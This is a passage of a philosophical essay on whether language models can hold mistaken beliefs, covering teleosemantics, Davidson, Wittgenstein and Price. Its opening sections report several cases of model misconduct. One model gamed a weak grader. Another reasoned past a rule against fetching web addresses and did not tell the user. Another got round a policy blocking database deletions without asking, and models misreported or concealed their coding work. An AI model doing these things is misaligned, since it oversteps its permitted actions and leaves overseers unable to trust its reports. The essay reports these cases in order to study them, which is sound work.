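OpenAI also trained a model using a weak grader it could fool, for both replies and confessions. The replies increasingly exploited the grader's weaknesses, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all the model's violations. OpenAI suggests that a truthful account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a consistent false one. This is plausible for a miscounted sentence, where the evidence is in the reply, but less clear for a false statement that neither the model nor the grader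 recognises as false, since an honest-sounding claim to have complied would score just as well.

Almost all the violations the model failed to confess occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't detect its mistake. Confession training makes a model more likely to report errors it can already detect, but doesn't help it detect new ones. If a user asks for accurate answers and the model names Sydney as the capital of Australia without detecting the error, it can honestly report that it followed every instruction.

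It is also hard to tell a violation the model missed from one it concealed, because the confession would read the same in both cases. The model's written reasoning may help distinguish them. In a case from Anthropic, a nearly finished version of Opus 5 had clear instructions not to fetch web addresses with a command-line tool. In its reasoning, the model quoted the rule and argued that it didn't apply. It then went ahead and did not tell the user. It can't have overlooked the rule, though it may have persuaded itself that it was complying.

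The newest models misreport their work less often. In OpenAI's tests chosen to provoke false claims about coding tasks, such as claims to have completed or verified something, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI made many changes to Astra's training, so these results don't show whether confession training contributed. OpenAI's system card also reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there, so the reasoning is a weaker check on what the model reports.

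Anthropic has tried to work around this problem by training a network to translate hidden states into short descriptions. It applied the method mostly to an early version of Opus 5, in transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged. In some of these transcripts, the descriptions indicated that the model represented facts as fabrications while it was inventing them. If the descriptions are accurate, the model in those cases had the information it needed to report honestly.

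In another transcript, a policy blocked the model from deleting rows from a database, and the model used a workaround without asking. The descriptions from just before it acted suggested that it believed the user had approved the deletion, although the conversation contained no such approval. If the model had faithfully reported this belief in a confession, it would have said that it had permission.

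## What philosophers require of a creature that can be mistaken

A model that believes a user approved a deletion is mistaken if the user approved nothing. This assumes that a network can have beliefs, or at least internal states that can be wrong. A thermometer that shows 30 degrees in a freezing room is also wrong, but only because people made it to measure temperature.

Philosophers have asked what gives an internal state a standard it can fail to meet and, as a separate question, what it takes to have the concept of a mistake. A frog that snaps at a pellet seems to have got something wrong, though it presumably has no concept of a mistake. A language model could likewise have states that can be wrong without having that concept.

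### How an internal state can be wrong

Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause it. If the smoke comes from a machine at a concert, a person who runs for the exit has made an error, but the smoke hasn't. Hidden states that vary with correctness carry information in the same way as smoke, so a successful probe doesn't show that the state it reads can be wrong. A state can be wrong only if it is supposed to do something.

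Teleosemantics is a family of theories that use an internal state's history to explain how it can be mistaken. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped past animals survive and reproduce, which is why hearts still exist. A heart that stops pumping still has this function but fails to perform it. Similarly, on these theories, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and evolution or learning favoured the state for this reason. The state misrepresents when it fails to do what it was selected to do.

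Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the example of brain cells that respond to edges in a visual scene. Evolution favoured these cells because they responded to real edges. In an illusion called Kanizsa's triangle, people see the outline of a triangle that nobody has drawn. The cells respond although there is no edge, so they misrepresent the scene, and they would do so even if no scientist had ever studied them.

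### What training selects for

Training also selects, since it keeps the changes to a network's weights that lower the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), point out that evolution starts from random mutations, whereas training moves the weights directly towards a lower loss. They don't think this difference matters, because both processes make some outcomes count as success and others as failure. This seems right, but it doesn't settle what counts as success. In pretraining, success means predicting the next token, so a state selected only for that fails when it leads to a bad prediction, whatever the facts are.

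Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that predicting tokens can serve a further function, such as describing the world accurately. Their main argument concerns post-training. Suppose developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one, then train a model on these choices. Training makes accurate answers more probable by strengthening the internal states that lead to them. Those states lead to accurate answers because they carry information about the facts, so training has selected them for tracking the facts. When one of them contributes to a false answer, it misrepresents. The states can have the function of tracking the facts even if the model is unreliable, just as a weak heart still has the function of pumping blood.

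The current version of their paper adds a more tentative argument about pretraining. People can describe any situation in a vast number of ways, so a network with limited capacity can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Its hidden states encoded whether each square held the current player's piece, the opponent's piece or nothing. When researchers changed the owner of a piece in the hidden states, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Training favoured this encoding because it helped to predict legal moves, which depend on the real position. A state that marked an occupied square as empty would therefore be wrong about the board.

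Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in limited domains, because texts can be wrong. If most texts name Sydney as Australia's capital, a state that tracks what people write will predict the text better than one that tracks which city is the capital.

Grindrod (2024) raises a different objection to the post-training argument in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. Since base models are already impressive, Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively marginal stage of training should determine whether a model's states are about anything in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is doesn't determine whether its states represent anything, since simple animals have states that do and a very complex system might have none.

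The reply is sound, but a related difficulty remains. Du found that the direction separating true from false statements was very similar before and after post-training, so feedback may have done little to create it. Biologists would say that training can still select something that was already there, because selection can maintain a trait as well as produce one. If feedback would have weakened the state had it not led to better answers, then the state persists because it led to them.

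Grindrod also imagines a model trained on an elaborate artificial language whose words refer to nothing. The model would predict that language well, so good prediction isn't enough to connect a model to the world. This doesn't refute the pretraining argument, which depends on where the text came from. Unlike the artificial language, the Othello transcripts recorded real games.

Grindrod concludes that we should look for meaning in the language rather than inside the model. On the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory, people keep using statements partly because statements often give hearers true beliefs, so producing true beliefs is their function. A model has learned its words from this history of use, and its sentences inherit the function. If it writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the sentence is false regardless of what happens inside the network. But this standard belongs to the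 language and applies equally to a misprinted timetable, so it doesn't give the model a standard of its own.

If teleosemantics is right, experiments on a network can't establish by themselves that its states can be wrong, because we also have to know what its training rewarded. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained model exactly. They accept that its states would represent nothing and so could not be wrong, because the network has no history. Yet the two networks would give identical answers, and every probe and patching experiment would give the same result on both.

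### Tracking the truth or winning approval

The imagined judges compare answers only for truth, but they have to rely on what they believe to be true. Suppose they are right about 95 of 100 questions and share a misconception about the other five. Suppose also that one internal state of the model tracks the facts and another tracks the judges' beliefs. On the 95 questions, both states lead to the same answers and earn the same reward. On the other five, only the state that tracks the judges' beliefs earns the reward, so training favours it where the two lead to different answers.

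Philosophers have had a similar dispute about frogs for decades. A frog has cells that respond to small, dark, moving things, and it shoots its tongue at flies and pellets alike. Grindrod takes the familiar view that a frog that snaps at a speck of dirt has mistaken it for a fly. But if the cells represent small dark things, the frog has made no mistake, since the speck is small and dark. Where frogs evolved, most small dark moving things were insects, so their evolutionary history fits whether the cells represent flies or small dark things. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection therefore can't determine what a state like the frog's represents.

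Philosophers have replied in several ways. Karen Neander, whose account of toads Goldstein and Levinstein describe, looks at what the cells respond to. Animals whose cells responded to small, dark, moving objects caught more flies, so she takes the cells to represent such objects. On her account, a frog's detector is working properly when the frog snaps at a pellet. Millikan looks instead at the systems that use the signal. Snapping benefits the frog only if there is food in front of it, so on her account the signal represents food and snapping at a pellet is an error.

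Elliott Sober distinguished between the things a process selects and the property it selects them for. His example is a child's toy that sorts balls through a series of holes, so that only the smallest reach the bottom. If the smallest balls happen to be green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. To find out what something was selected for, we ask which property caused it to be selected.

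None of these approaches supports the view that a language model's internal state represents whether an answer is true. On Neander's approach, the state would represent whatever features it responds to, which could be how familiar a name is or how strongly it goes with the question. On Millikan's, it would represent what had to be the case for the state to lead to reward, which is that the raters approved. The case for truth is weaker here than in the frog example, because a pellet does the frog no good, whereas a false answer that raters believe gets as much reward as a true one. By Sober's test, too, approval made the difference, because the reward stays the same if we keep the raters' approval fixed and change whether the answer is true.

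Coelho Mollo and Millière regard theories of representation as scientific tools for explaining behaviour, and think it misguided to demand more precision about what a state represents than the explanations need. This is reasonable for most questions. If the raters know the capital of Australia, it makes no difference whether we say that the model tracks the fact or their approval. But the two descriptions predict different behaviour when raters are misinformed or like to be agreed with, and they count different answers as errors. If a model says "Sydney" to satisfy misinformed raters, its answer is an error only if we describe the model as tracking the fact. Where training has made models give way to users' false beliefs, as Shapira and colleagues describe, approval is the better explanation.

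A better defence of truth as the model's standard is that raters often prefer an answer because they know it is right, and developers ask for truthful answers. Truth is then part of the reason these answers earned rewards, just as temperature is part of the reason engineers keep one thermostat design and discard another. The standard can come from outside the model, since a frog's eyes also owe their function to events outside the frog. But this defence makes truth the model's standard only to the extent that approval depended on it. Approval may have depended heavily on truth for questions about capitals, but perhaps hardly at all for questions about the quality of the user's poem.

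In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) concede that feedback may connect a model only to what raters believe. They add that human perception raises a similar problem, since our eyes might connect us only to how things look. But an animal that sees solid ground where there is none will fall, while a model that gives a false answer can still win approval if the answer looks right to raters and they don't check it.

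Checked-answer rewards come closer to supplying a standard of truth, because a crashing program or a wrong sum normally fails however good it looks. It is therefore more plausible that training has given a model states whose function is to track sums than states whose function is to track capitals. Even this depends on the checker, as the triangle with the faulty key shows. So a model probably does have states that can be wrong by a standard its training gave it, but that standard is close to truth only in some areas. In others, an error is just an answer that people dislike.

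### What makes a state a belief

Even a state that represents the world may not be a belief. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, which Hofweber and colleagues explain by comparing believing with imagining. If someone imagines that she is the head chef of a French restaurant, nothing is wrong with her imagining just because she isn't, but if she believes it, her belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen.

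They argue that pretraining doesn't give a model's states this standard. A base model might build a detailed picture of the world in order to predict text, but the picture would be good or bad only as a means of prediction, so a simpler, false picture would be better if it predicted the text better. Perception, feedback that rewards truthfulness, or training on text that developers chose because it was true could change what the states are for and turn them into beliefs. Training on text that just happens to be true would not be enough, because the standard depends on what the states are supposed to do.

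A standard of truth also gives a system a reason to correct itself when its beliefs conflict. A pure text predictor has no such reason, because the internet contradicts itself and a base model that reproduces the contradictions is modelling its text correctly. Suppose a model outputs that Sydney is the capital of Australia, that the federal parliament meets in the capital, and that parliament meets in Canberra. If these are beliefs, at least one of them is false, and the model can detect this without consulting an outside source.

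Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. They take the probability of each way of agreeing and each way of disagreeing when asked "Is it the case that *p*?", then compute

strength of belief in *p* = agree / (agree + disagree).

If a model asked about Canberra gives a total probability of 0.6 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.2 to "no" and its equivalents, and 0.2 to evasions, the strength is 0.75. The formula gives a number for any network that can produce the words, including a base model, which by their own argument has no beliefs. The number measures how strongly the model tends to agree, and training that rewards agreement will raise it. It can't show that the state behind the answer has truth as its standard.

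### Whether chatbots are indifferent to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, deny that truth plays any such role. Building on Frankfurt's account, they distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its designers built it to produce text that looks human-written, not to convey facts. They leave more open whether it has intentions, which the hard kind would require.

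The argument works best for base models. Applied to a chatbot after post-training, it risks the redescription fallacy because it treats the first training objective as the only one. Even the models in the *Machine Bullshit* experiments were not wholly indifferent to the facts. If such models can be concerned about facts at all, it would be fair to call these ones "insufficiently concerned".

Frankfurt's bullshitter is a person who could care whether he is right but doesn't. A broken thermometer can't care about the temperature, so nobody would call it indifferent. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, object to describing chatbots' errors in terms taken from human psychology. Their warning is useful, and "false statement" is often a better term than "hallucination" or "bullshit". But choosing a neutral term doesn't tell us whether a model's false statement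 is also a mistaken belief, which depends on what its training selected for.

### Davidson on surprise

Donald Davidson thought that a creature couldn't have beliefs unless it grasped that they might be false. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he imagines believing there is a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and being surprised to find no coin. To be surprised in this sense, he has to notice that what he believed differs from how things are, so he needs the idea of a belief that can be true or false. Davidson argued that anything with beliefs must be capable of such surprise.

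He also argued that this idea comes from communication. Two people respond to the same thing and to each other's responses. When their responses differ, they can form the thought that one of them is wrong. A creature that had never interpreted another's speech would have no source for the contrast between how things seem and how they are.

The obvious objection to Davidson is that animals and infants seem to have beliefs without having the concept of a mistaken belief. In an example from Norman Malcolm, a dog chases a cat, which runs up a maple while the dog barks at the oak next to it. We would naturally say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Children younger than about four usually answer wrongly when asked where someone with out-of-date information will look for an object, yet it would be strange to deny that a three-year-old believes her toy is in the box. Davidson accepted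 that dogs and infants have no beliefs in the strict sense, though he agreed that talking as if they have them is often the best way to explain their behavior.

Davidson's critics have the stronger argument. He conflates having a state that can be wrong with being able to think about such a state, and teleosemantics can explain the dog's error without assuming that the dog has a concept of error. But his account of surprise still describes what it takes to have that concept.

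A language model fits this description awkwardly. It has a command of language, which Davidson thought animals lacked, and it constantly receives messages from people who disagree with it. But a text-only model and its user don't respond to the same object the way two people looking at a tree do. When they discuss Canberra, the model responds to descriptions of the city. It is also unclear what would count as surprise, which for Davidson is a mismatch between a belief and the world. When Anthropic inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply, the result came close, but the mismatch was between what the model had been about to say and what appeared in the text.

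One sign that a model has the concept of a mistake would be that when it corrects a belief, it also corrects what it inferred from that belief. Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and uses this to work out the distance from the capital to Melbourne. If it then learns from an atlas that the capital is Canberra, and grasps that its earlier belief was false, it should see that the distance is wrong too. A model that has only learned that raters like a gracious retraction could say "I was wrong" about the capital and leave the distance unchanged. Raters might reward both replies equally, because few would check the distance.

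### Wittgenstein on seeming right

In section 258 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. He has only his own impression to go on in judging whether today's sensation is the same as last week's. Wittgenstein writes that in this case "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", which only means that we can't talk about "right" here. There is a standard only if someone can be wrong about whether he has met it.

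A few sections later he considers someone who checks one memory against another that isn't independent of it, and compares him to a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true. The comparison also applies to checking a model's answer by sampling it again, though not exactly, because a model's answers can differ from one another, unlike copies of a newspaper. But if a model answers "Sydney" twenty times, the last nineteen answers provide no independent evidence that the first is correct.

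Unlike the diarist, a chatbot uses a public language, so anyone can check what it says. The difficulty is whether the difference between seeming right and being right ever affected it. When training rewards approval, an answer that only seems right has the same effect on the weights as one that is right, as long as raters approve both. A rater can recognize that she might be wrong and check an atlas, but her doubt affects the reward only if she acts on it.

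Arai and Tsugawa (2024) see no problem in this. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, they argue that a chatbot's exchanges with people establish what counts as correct for it, with negative feedback acting as a sanction, and they defend a theory on which truth for such a system is a matter of consensus. If the raters agree on "Sydney", then "Sydney" would be correct for the model. But the raters would then have the diarist's problem as a group, because whatever seemed right to them would be right.

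They point out that if someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to believe the replacement, and they say that people can easily distort the truths a model has access to. This counts against their own view, because people can distort a truth only if it doesn't depend on what people agree to say.

Defenders of the consensus view could answer that Wittgenstein, as many readers understand him, thought rules depend on shared practices. But the practice of naming capitals involves more than agreeing on an answer. People also consult maps, trust some sources over others and admit when everyone in the room was wrong. Pretraining text records much of this, including arguments in which one person with good evidence corrects a majority. A model might therefore learn more about correctness from the text than from a rater's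 choice between two answers, and training on approval could strengthen or weaken what it has learned.

### Price on disagreement

In *Truth as Convenient Friction* (2003), Huw Price distinguishes three norms for making claims: speakers should say only what they believe, have good grounds for it, and say what is true. He then imagines a community that follows the first two norms but not the third. Its members criticise each other for insincerity and poor reasoning. But if one sincerely says that Australia's capital is Sydney and another that it is Canberra, and each has grounds, neither sees anything to resolve. They treat the difference as we do when one person prefers tea and another coffee.

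The norm of truth gives speakers who disagree a reason to argue and look for evidence, because by that norm at least one of them is wrong, even before either knows which. This is the friction in Price's title, and he thinks we couldn't have conversations as we know them without it.

Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, the user replies "I think it's Sydney", and the model answers "You're right, I apologise". If the model still estimates that Canberra is more likely, it has broken the norm of sincerity. It has also smoothed over the disagreement. A model that keeps repeating "Canberra" has the right answer, but it also fails to follow Price's third norm. To follow that norm, either model would have to respond to the disagreement by trying to find out which claim is true, whether by giving reasons, asking for the user's source or looking the answer up. It should then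 yield to good evidence but not to mere insistence.

Gemma did not meet this standard when it dropped its hidden first answers to follow an adviser no more accurate than a coin toss. But the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested scored factual answers above agreeable ones more often than not. Raters follow the norm of truth and often dislike a chatbot that gives up a fact too easily. Training on their approval can therefore pass on some of Price's friction, though it passes on the least where raters prefer agreement.

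### A test with false beliefs

Anyone who has the concept of a mistake must be able to distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, tested 24 models on this distinction with 13,000 questions. In one task, a user states a belief and asks whether she holds it, for example "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Do I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" The right answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true.

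Models did well when the belief was true and much worse when it was false. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The newer models in the study answered correctly 95% of the time when the false belief was a third person's, compared with 62.6% when it was the user's own.

The same models could separate belief from fact for a third person, so these results probably don't reflect a complete inability to do so. The failures look more like misplaced attempts to correct the user. Training teaches a chatbot not to endorse a user's falsehoods, and a question that repeats a falsehood resembles a request to endorse it. So the model answers whether the claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. This is the reverse of sycophancy, but in both cases the model fails to separate the user's opinion from the fact. Someone with a firm grasp of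 the difference would say, "Yes, you do believe that, but it's false."

The 95% is not strong evidence of such a grasp either. The answer is in the first sentence of the prompt, so a program that copied it would score 100% with no idea of truth or falsehood. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may behave differently. Researchers could learn more by telling a model that one of its earlier answers in a conversation was false, then asking what it had believed and checking whether it reports the old belief or replaces it with the truth.

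### Detecting an error, understanding it and minding it

A smoke alarm detects smoke without understanding fire. To detect errors in this sense, a model needs only an internal state that varies with whether its answer is wrong and affects what it does next. The probe and patching experiments suggest that models have such states for some kinds of error, though the states often track something other than truth.

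To understand an error as an error, the model would also have to treat an answer as failing a standard that doesn't depend on its own confidence or anyone's approval. It would have to apply that standard to other people's answers as well as its own, revise whatever rested on the false claim, and take disagreement as a reason to find out who is right. A model could have some of these abilities in mathematics and few of them in a conversation about the user's poem.

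A creature minds an error when being wrong matters to it. In an essay from the early months of ChatGPT, the philosopher Jacob Browning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that people are bound by norms because they have a reputation to lose and feel shame when others catch them in a lie. Chatbots more or less conform to the same norms without being bound by them. They "don't care", and a chatbot might even apologise for a right answer if a user calls it wrong.

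Much of the essay's evidence is bad behaviour by early chatbots, but better behaviour wouldn't by itself make a model care more. A chatbot could also lack shame and still understand its errors, though Browning and LeCun tend to assume otherwise. A bored clerk on his last day may understand that he has entered the wrong figure and not mind. Caring doesn't require understanding either, since a dog that cowers when its owner shouts may mind a great deal and have no idea what it did wrong.

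Of the three, only minding bears directly on welfare. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, one important account explains harm in terms of desires, though they allow that consciousness may also be necessary. If a model wanted its answers to be true, a false one would frustrate that desire. If it could suffer, being wrong might be unpleasant. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on whether models have desires inconclusive. A model can have an internal signal that an answer is wrong without having a desire for it to be right. A low reward in training is a number used to change the weights, and it need not be unpleasant for anything.

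Anthropic observed that representations of negative emotions rose when the model gave the wrong answer during answer thrashing, which is the closest thing to evidence that a model minds being wrong. But a network can represent frustration without being frustrated, as it must when it writes about a frustrated character. And if a model trained on approval does mind something, it may be disapproval rather than error. A creature can dread disapproval without having the concept of a mistake, and such a creature would be as troubled by a user's objection to a right answer as by one to a wrong answer.
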